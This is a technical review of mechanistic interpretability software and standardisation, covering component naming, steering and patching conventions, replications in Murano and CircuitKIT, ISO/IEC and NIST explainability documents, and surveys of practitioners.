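Interpretability software would be easier to standardise than the interpretation of its output. A standard could cover the names of model components, the interfaces through which scripts call a toolkit, the file formats for saved results, or the tests of whether a result is valid. On the running prompt, a name identifies the output of head 9.9 at the final "to", an interface determines how a script requests that output, and a file format determines whether another library can load the saved copy. Only a validity test provides evidence about whether the head copies "Mary".

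### Names for model components

The residual stream after block 5 has a different address in each piece of software:

| Software | Address |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, GPT-2 | Output of `transformer.h[5]` |
| Hugging Face, Llama | Output of `model.layers[5]` |
| TransformerLens, older name | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` |
| Murano | Layer 5, module `residual` |

Dumas designed nnterp to map every supported model onto one tree, which starts with `embed_tokens`, followed by numbered `layers` that each contain `self_attn` and `mlp`, then `ln_final` and `lm_head`. Users with an unusual model write a short configuration listing each part's original name. The tree treats the feed-forward block as a single unit, so it has no standard name for a router or an individual expert.

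Murano builds on nnterp and uses more specific addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query vector of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token position. A step that ranks heads can pass such addresses to a step that patches them. But according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, every operation except path patching rejects addresses that specify queries, keys or values. Murano also translates the usual names for the residual stream and for the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, but it stores any other module path as the user typed it, so those addresses may work on only one architecture.

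Token positions are harder to specify than layers. Counting from zero, the second "John" in the running prompt is at position 9, or 10 in TransformerLens, which adds a token at the start by default. Counting from the end gives −5 in both cases, but this fails if the software pads the end of shorter prompts in a batch, because −1 then refers to padding. It would be safer to identify the word by its role, such as "the repeated name", and let the software find its position in each prompt.

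The same activation name can refer to different values, because TransformerLens's weight processing can change the residual stream. An activation's address is therefore complete only if it includes the model release, the library version and the weight processing. These are easy to record. An early mistake in a naming standard would also be easy to correct, because a library can keep old names working as aliases.

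### Interfaces and file formats

Murano also offers a model for a shared interface. Each operation is a step that declares which results it reads and writes, and may declare their types. Before a step runs, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared types, but it doesn't check the step's output against its declaration. The part that connects steps to a language model can in principle be replaced, but its only implementation so far follows nnsight's conventions, so nobody has shown that the interface suits a different library.

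Common interfaces are less urgent than common names because a short adapter can translate one library's calls into another's, but an adapter can't help if similar calls do different things. Murano steers with an autoencoder feature by adding the feature's direction, rescaled to length one and multiplied by a chosen strength. An earlier Anthropic study that inspired this example instead clamped the feature, fixing its activation at a chosen value. If a feature is already active at 3 and the user asks for 5, clamping raises it by 2, while addition raises it by about 5.

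The units of steering strength matter too. Bayat Makou and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature for California on four unrelated prompts. At a strength of 420, two of the outputs they show contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four outputs became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Neither value can be carried over to a library that doesn't rescale the direction first.

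File formats need similar detail. In Murano, a user finds the California feature by specifying a released collection, one autoencoder in that collection, and the feature's number, 1466, which applies only within that autoencoder. A file for an attribution graph would need to identify the transcoders and the rule for removing weak connections. It would also need to record the size of the error terms, because a graph without them looks more complete than it is. Murano can save the result types it recognises but skips others, usually with a warning, so a saved experiment may be missing results that another researcher needs.

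### A four-premise argument for standardising a method

Standardising a method requires more than shared names and files. This reference uses the following argument, which is its own and not an established test:

1. The method's output has an agreed definition.
2. Independent implementations return the same answer.
3. A test with a known answer exists.
4. The user's remaining choices are few, or a convention fixes them.

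If all four premises hold, two researchers who apply the method to the same model should get comparable results, and a third can check them. Nobody can implement a method without a definition. If implementations disagree, either the written standard is ambiguous or the method is unstable. A known answer makes it possible to certify a tool, and a limit on choices prevents two compliant tools from producing opposite rankings. These premises don't guarantee that a method is useful, since researchers could agree on how to compute an uninformative number.

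| Method | Agreed definition | Same answer | Known-answer test | Few choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation access | Yes | Yes, within rounding | Yes | Yes |
| Input attribution | Only for single formulas | Expected with equal settings | For the arithmetic | No |
| Probes | Yes | In doubt | Disputed | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | Mostly | For the operation | Not yet |
| Circuit discovery | No | Not shown | For small or planted circuits | No |
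| Training sparse autoencoders | Only for the loss | No | On synthetic data | No |

Activation access satisfies all four premises for the residual stream and the outputs of whole blocks. The model's released code defines the correct values, and toolkits can match them to within rounding error. In models that add attention output directly to the stream, a second test can check the labels, because the stream after attention minus the stream before it must equal the attention output. The remaining choices are number format, attention code, weight processing and the extra starting token, and a paper can state them in one sentence.

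The verdict doesn't extend to attention weights, since access to them can break when Hugging Face changes its code.

Input attribution is not ready to be standardised, because its results depend on choices left to the user. For integrated gradients, the completeness property can be used to check the arithmetic but not the choice of baseline, target or unit of text. Input attribution also lacks an agreed definition. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The 24 who had used attribution named 16 different techniques between them. A much narrower method could meet the requirements for standardisation, for example "delete this sentence and report the change in the log probability of the original response". It would need an equally narrow name, because it measures the effect of one deletion, not importance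 in general.

Probes have a clear output, accuracy on labelled data, but the evidence that it is reproducible is poor. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of a 2024 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who had looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2-13B. The probe accuracies differed from the originals by as much as 10.53 percentage points across 24 comparisons, although the interventions gave almost the same results. Adding the direction to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE", against 0.85 in the original, and subtracting it from true statements closed 0.98, against 0.97.

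That comparison used logistic regression probes and probes based on the difference between average activations. Each should have essentially one solution given the same activations, labels, data split and settings. A gap of ten points therefore suggests that one of those inputs differed, so the problem seems to be a lack of shared conventions as much as the software. Control tasks provide a test with a partly known answer, but researchers dispute what a high score on random tags means.

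After activation access, activation patching is the closest to being ready to standardise. An implementation can be checked with two tests that have exact answers. Patching an activation back into the run it came from must change nothing, and restoring the whole residual stream at every position after one layer must give a normalised effect of 1. Murano's results on the running task also mostly agree with the original results. The three name movers had the three strongest negative effects, and the two negative name movers had the two strongest positive effects.

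Smaller claims about the circuit reproduced less well. Changing the queries of the name movers through the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference for heads 9.9 and 10.0, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. Mean ablation of all three name movers raised the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a 5% fall. Both changes are small, and the average used for ablation may have come from different prompts. But the changes have opposite signs, so a standard for patching would have to specify the replacement value, the direction of the patch, the measure and the rule for building prompt pairs. Zhang and Nanda's advice to use the logit difference and natural word replacements is a reasonable start.

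Circuit discovery is not ready to be standardised because it lacks a fixed definition of a circuit. What counts as part of a circuit depends on the type of ablation used. The MIB benchmark specifies the type of ablation for its four tasks but does not establish which type is right for other tasks.

Training a sparse autoencoder is not repeatable enough to standardise, because changing the random seed alone is enough to change many of the features. Users must also choose a sparsity level, a non-linearity and an architecture, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has formally linked these choices to what the features explain. A released autoencoder, however, has fixed weights, so two correct programs should compute the same feature strengths from the same activation. A standard could therefore cover how tools store and run autoencoders long before it could cover how to train them.

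### What ISO and NIST have published

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the first edition of TS 6254, their document on explainability, in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is a Technical Specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for an AI system's behaviour. Under this definition, a grid of patching scores could count as an explanation for a researcher but not for a judge.

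The specification is a guide for people who have to choose methods or comply with regulation. It covers the stages of a system's life, a taxonomy of methods, and the aims of groups such as developers, users, auditors and regulators. ISO/IEC call the list of approaches "non-exhaustive", and the stated scope is to describe methods and advise on where they apply, which is much less than specifying how to compute them. An annex covers concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft, it had headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, which are risks of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

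Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on quality and standards, lists TS 6254 and an ISO/IEC taxonomy of transparency in a fact sheet on standards for the EU's AI Act. A company could follow TS 6254, a published standard on explainability, and still have no standard way to compute an attribution score.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on the subject since at least 2019. NIST (2019) listed explainability among the requirements that standards for trustworthy AI should cover. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, then proposed that an explainable system should:

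- supply evidence or reasons for its output;
- make them understandable to the intended audience;
- reflect correctly how the system produced the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

These principles apply to whole systems and don't specify any method. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Five years later the same problem remains, because most methods lack a known-answer test.

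NIST's "Zero Drafts" project writes preliminary standards and passes them to standards organisations for further work, but neither of its two pilot drafts is about interpretability. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) was open for comments until 16 September. The other draft will set out a general framework for testing and evaluation and won't focus on specific methods. Interpretability is also not among the topics NIST listed as passed over for the pilot, which were AI terminology and system designs, and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content.

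This fits NIST's criterion for future topics, that the material should be "mature enough for standardization". NIST likewise wrote in its 2024 plan for AI standards that a formal standard typically needs foundational technical work first. The documentation draft may still be a useful precedent, because it lists fields that a developer should or could fill in. A similar list for an attribution score could require the baseline, target and unit of text without specifying which baseline is best.

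### Whether foundations should come before methods

In a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research has developed methods before agreeing on goals and tests. They want the field to reverse its priorities, but don't ask for a pause on new methods. Their criticism is aimed mainly at methods that claim to help people do something, and less at work that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding.

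Their evidence includes a survey of 617 papers from six machine-learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove irrelevant papers and to answer 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed.

| Claim made by the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
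| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation measure | 17% |
| Includes a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Includes a study with human users | 11% |

The first figure in the table is the most convincing because it is high and varies little between conferences, from 75% to 80%. The 11% figure for definitions is weaker evidence. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the overall error rate could be as large as the figure itself. The question also asked for a definition of explainability or interpretability in general, so a paper can define integrated gradients exactly and still count as having no definition.

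The sample also doesn't perfectly match the position paper's argument, which is about explanations of finished models. Gemini classed only about a quarter of the papers as mainly about such explanations, and about half as mainly about models that are interpretable by design. The shares among papers on finished models alone could be quite different.

The survey of practitioners supports the case more directly. Of the 34 respondents, 53% chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and only 29% because it was backed by rigorous research. 44% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and 26% said they hadn't known how to set the method's parameters. These difficulties match the premises about known answers and user choices. But 24 of the respondents worked in universities and only four had used mechanistic interpretability,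 so the survey is weak evidence about people who patch activations or train autoencoders.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer the objection that agreement can emerge from trial and error, as it did in deep learning, where practice came before theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in measurably better predictions, while explainability has no such signal. This seems right for attribution but too sweeping for circuit discovery, where MIB gives researchers a shared score to improve, although that score depends on one kind of ablation.

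Another objection is that practical tests are enough, because quick methods can help people now while foundations may take years. The survey offers some support, since 76% of respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and the survey paper cites earlier work in which users were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Practical success is better evidence when someone can confirm the result without the method, as Anthropic's auditors could when descriptions of activations led them to faulty training data.

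Early standards could also entrench poor methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that many current methods are so flawed that refining them into foundations would be counterproductive. They answer that "foundations" means goals and evaluations under which future methods can operate, not theorems about existing methods. Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, takes a similar position on AI standards in general and supports filling scientific gaps before writing standards.

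Evaluations can also be standardised too early. If a standards body had adopted SAEBench in 2025, the two measures that Chanin later recommended dropping would have given developers a reason to prefer undertrained autoencoders until someone revised the standard. Requiring researchers to report their baseline, type of ablation or random seed carries much less of this risk, because it favours no setting and remains useful if the preferred setting changes.

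## From published method to usable software: what gets lost

A paper that introduces a method usually describes one study with one set of choices. A library has to support other models and prompts, so its developers pick defaults for settings that the paper fixed or never mentioned. Rerunning a published experiment in a library shows how much those choices matter, and Murano's developers did this for two studies.

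### The name movers in Murano

Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the running prompt. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they replaced the output at the final token with the same head's output on a corrupted prompt and held every other head at its clean value. They scored the result as

$$100 \times \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

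where $s$ is the average logit difference. The sweep picked out the same three name movers and two negative name movers as the original study. The name movers also put 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers passed names through these heads' output weights, the right name was among the top five tokens in 96% to 100% of cases. These checks show that the heads tend to copy names, but not that they copied the answer in the original run.

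The findings about the S-inhibition heads reproduced less well. In the original study, these heads act on the name movers' queries and not on their values, which carry the content a head copies. Murano also found no measurable effect through values, but the effect through queries held for only two of the three name movers and not for head 9.6.

The exception may not contradict the original result. Murano's comparison lists that result only as "effect reported", with no figure for each head, so head 9.6 could have differed from the others there too. The rise could also depend on the prompts, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used one fixed set and didn't systematically test others. The two successful effects are also hard to compare in size between studies, because Murano reports each as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the corrupted prompts reduce the logit difference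 from about 3.5 to zero, the 28.9% for head 9.9 corresponds to 1.0 logits, but if they reverse it to −3.5, the same percentage corresponds to 2.0.

Mean ablation of all three name movers slightly raised the logit difference, whereas in the original study it slightly lowered it. Murano's ablation step can estimate the average or use one that the user supplies, and that choice could plausibly account for a difference of a few percent. In both studies, removing the three heads hardly changed the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues also found the backup heads that had taken over. Someone who ran only Murano's ablation step would get the result without that explanation, and could easily conclude that the name movers play no part in the task.

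### The truth directions

The second study was Marks and Tegmark's work on directions for true and false statements. In Murano's version, the researchers recorded LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream at layer 14, on the last token of true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. They subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction. They then added or subtracted this direction on a separate set of statements, at the two positions around the final full stop, in layers 8 to 14.

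Both intervention effects came within 0.03 of the original values. Differences this small could come from rounding or minor details of the prompts.

The gap of over ten points in probe accuracy is harder to explain. Some contrast with the intervention results is expected, because this gap is the largest of 24 differences and the intervention comparison has only two. The tests also differ in that a classifier needs a cut-off as well as a direction, while an intervention doesn't. Suppose true statements in the training data average 3 along the direction and false ones 1, so the cut-off is 2. If every activation in a new dataset is 1.5 higher, the averages are 4.5 and 2.5, and the probe classifies almost everything as true even though the direction still separates the two groups. Two programs that centre their data differently could therefore agree on interventions and disagree on accuracy,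 though nobody has tested whether this happened here.

The close match on interventions needed some custom code. Murano's built-in steering step rescales a direction to length one, whereas this experiment uses the raw difference between the averages, so a newcomer who used the built-in step would have run a different experiment. The researchers turned rescaling off when they computed the direction and wrote their own function to add it.

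### Names, formats and order

Most studies use several operations, and researchers often take them from different libraries. Bayat Makou and colleagues list the work this creates: translating component names, converting one library's output into another's input, putting dependent operations in order, and connecting the intervention code to the evaluation code. Translating names is awkward partly because, as Dumas points out, the differences between Hugging Face models reflect real differences in architecture. A translation table doesn't help when a model lacks the component being named.

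Murano's shared addresses reduce the renaming and conversion. But the library checks a step's inputs only when the step is about to run, so a mistake in the last step may not be found until after hours of computation. A separate command checks the order of the whole pipeline in advance, but it assumes that no results exist yet, so it is unsuitable for continuing an earlier run. Neither check detects wrong inputs that have the expected type. If a user swaps the clean and corrupted prompts, for example, the pipeline runs the reverse experiment without reporting a problem.

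Murano needs less code than nnsight, and steering with an autoencoder feature takes 13 statements in Murano, against 24 in SAELens. But Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test how long users take, how many mistakes they make, or how much work it is to add a new method.

The steering example is short but contains a choice that is easy to miss. It ranks eight candidate features for "California" and takes the first whose three most promoted tokens include that word. If none qualifies, the code uses the top-ranked candidate without warning.

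### CircuitKIT and the stages of circuit analysis

Circuit research has the same problem, but more severely. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three stages: finding a circuit, testing it, and using it to change the model. Researchers have published methods for each stage in separate code repositories with incompatible file formats. Each repository also uses its own fixed type of ablation, so scores from different papers wouldn't be comparable even if the formats matched.

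The CircuitKIT library stores every circuit in one format, which records the model, the task, the algorithm, its settings and a score for each component. The library has 13 discovery algorithms, six tests and seven applications, such as pruning and steering. Connecting every algorithm to every test and application separately would take 169 converters, but with a shared format each of the 26 parts needs only one.

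CircuitKIT also helps users prepare data. Most of its algorithms need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which are available for the names task but not for a company's own spreadsheet of questions. Users can write templates that build the pairs from the spreadsheet's columns, or have the library generate corrupted versions by swapping names or other words. Two of the better-tested algorithms need only clean prompts.

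The developers tested six algorithms on GPT-2 small and the names task. In the table, the patching score is measured after replacing everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted run, and the ablation score after setting it to zero. Both are 1 if the circuit matches the full model. The fourth column counts how many of 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit appear among the algorithm's top 15 components. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the developers removed 30% of the heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured how much of its accuracy on yes/no questions remained.

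| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation | Known heads found | Accuracy kept after pruning Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 86.6% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 57.1% |
| EAP with an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 92.7% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | – |
| IBCircuit (trains a mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 98.6% |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 50.2% |

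The perfect patching scores are less impressive than they look because, at the setting used, a circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 of 144 heads. Seth and colleagues describe CD-T as finding a faithful circuit unlike the known one. But CD-T's top 15 components include all 12 of GPT-2 small's feed-forward blocks, which the known circuit excludes by definition, so the comparison could not have given CD-T credit for them.

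ACDC's poor result is partly due to the shared format. The algorithm normally determines how many connections to keep, but CircuitKIT converts its output into a fixed number of components. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to this conversion, not to the search itself. A toolkit's version of a method can therefore produce quite different circuits from the published method of the same name.

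Across six model families and two tasks, EAP with integrated gradients scored at least 0.91 on patching, while its ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Circuits from different samples of the data had an overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.80 to 0.92. This overlap is good, although two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54.

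The most worrying disagreement came from a test on user-supplied data. CircuitKIT used a spreadsheet of harmless and harmful requests to find a circuit for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour on the patching test. But when everything outside it was set to zero, the circuit favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favours complying with harmless ones. An engineer who saw only the patching score might think it safe to remove the rest of the model.

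The pruning results are similar. EAP with integrated gradients is the library's recommended default, yet it kept little more accuracy than random pruning did (51.9%). Across ten ways of ranking components, higher patching scores went with worse accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). As Seth and colleagues acknowledge, this result comes from one model, one dataset and one random seed, so it doesn't establish a general rule. For compression to lower numerical precision, the ablation score was a reliable predictor (0.73), but the patching score was not. For fine-tuning, updating weights selected using a circuit was no better on average than updating a random selection of the same size. These results weaken the case for several of the library's own applications, and the developers deserve credit for publishing them.

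CircuitKIT's source code is public, but its licence isn't open source. The licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audits, but forbids commercial exploitation and any use that degrades the safety behaviour of deployed models. An engineer using CircuitKIT to compress a model for a commercial product would need a separate licence, whereas Interpreto's MIT licence allows commercial use. CircuitKIT also depends on version 2 of TransformerLens and doesn't yet support version 3.

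### Defaults that hide assumptions

One of CircuitKIT's demonstrations shows how much a default can matter. Its four lines of code run EAP with integrated gradients on GPT-2 and the names task without specifying a circuit size. The ablation score is 0.33, compared with 0.70 in the table above for the same model, task and algorithm. The demonstration's circuit has 46 components, about 30% of the model's 156 heads and feed-forward blocks, while the table's circuit has 70%. This difference in size may explain the gap in scores, but a user who copied the code would have no reason to suspect it.

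Other defaults change what a result refers to:

| Library | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitKIT | Drops a pair if its two prompts have different numbers of tokens | The circuit describes only the pairs that remain |
| CircuitKIT | Counts the numbers a feed-forward block reads and writes as its "neurons" | GPT-2 small has 768 per block, and not the usual 3,072 |
| Murano | Lets feed-forward blocks respond during path patching | A "direct" effect on a head can include routes through those blocks |
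| Interpreto | Asks the labelling model for short, distinctive labels | A different instruction can give the same concept another name |

Each of these is defensible. Dropping mismatched pairs, for example, avoids comparing activations at positions that don't correspond. But it removed 69 of 334 rows in the refusal experiment, and the dropped rows may not be a random sample. On the running prompt, they would tend to be those with rare names, which tokenisers split into several pieces, so the resulting circuit would mostly reflect common names. Padding the shorter prompt instead wouldn't solve this, because it alters the text. It would help more if the library printed the number of dropped rows and a few examples beside every score.

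### When a concept makes no sense

Defaults also make it harder to tell what went wrong when an explanation looks bad. Poché and colleagues point out that an uninterpretable concept can come from the model, the method that learned the concepts, or the labelling, and that users "lack ways to determine which one".

In Interpreto's own example, the toolkit learned 20 concepts from a small Qwen3 model's activations on 100 news texts, and GPT-4.1-nano labelled them. Several of the first ten labels are similar, including "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". The model may have several distinct representations of names, the learning method may have split one representation into pieces, or the concepts may differ in ways that the labelling model failed to describe.

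Rewriting the labelling instruction tests whether the labels depend on its wording, and retraining with another random seed tests whether the same concepts reappear. If all four concepts still appear after both changes, they are more likely to come from the model, but they could also recur because names are common in news. Intervening on each concept separately would be better evidence, since four different effects on the output would mean that the concepts differ in more than their labels.

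The fault can also lie outside all three. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone debugs an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but many predictions are wrong. The learned concepts suggest that the model confuses fear with sadness, and further checks show that two data sources number the emotions differently. The concepts were useful because they led to a question with a definite answer.

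### What practitioners use and need

Studies of practitioners suggest that few people make such checks. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of the 34 respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35% had used quantitative measures, and 24% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mostly tests its plausibility, so the story about John already having the drink could pass. Respondents also had trouble explaining results to end users (44%) and fitting explanations into their workflow (38%), problems that no attribution formula addresses.

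Interviews have produced less favourable results than the survey, in which most respondents said explanations had helped. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. They report that 73% of interviewees had low satisfaction with current methods. Both findings can be true, because people can find a method helpful and still be dissatisfied with it. Both samples are small and self-selected. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 experts to recruit 15. The interviewees wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, but disagreed about what "explainability" means and struggled to judge whether an explanation was good.

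Neither study covers probes, patching or autoencoders in much depth. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) is an older study of data work at Google, where all ten participants relied on spreadsheets even though colleagues were building specialised tools. Spreadsheets were quick to learn and easy to share, and interpretability libraries have to compete with those advantages.

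The best evidence on methods that look inside a model comes from beginners. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) first ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B through a code notebook. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student couldn't tell how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this.

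Programming was an obstacle, but the students had more trouble designing experiments. They could write a single prompt, but not a set of prompts that would test a general claim. One student produced more graphs than they could read. Several asked for a way to intervene on the model because they realised the logit lens alone didn't show what the model uses.

Lincroft and colleagues then built PatchLens, which runs in a browser and needs no code. Users see each layer's state as likely tokens in a grid, and patch an activation by dragging one cell onto another. In a study with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the transformer architecture. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. The comparison of what the two groups had learned was inconclusive, and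 Lincroft and colleagues do not claim that PatchLens teaches better or that the two tools teach equally well.
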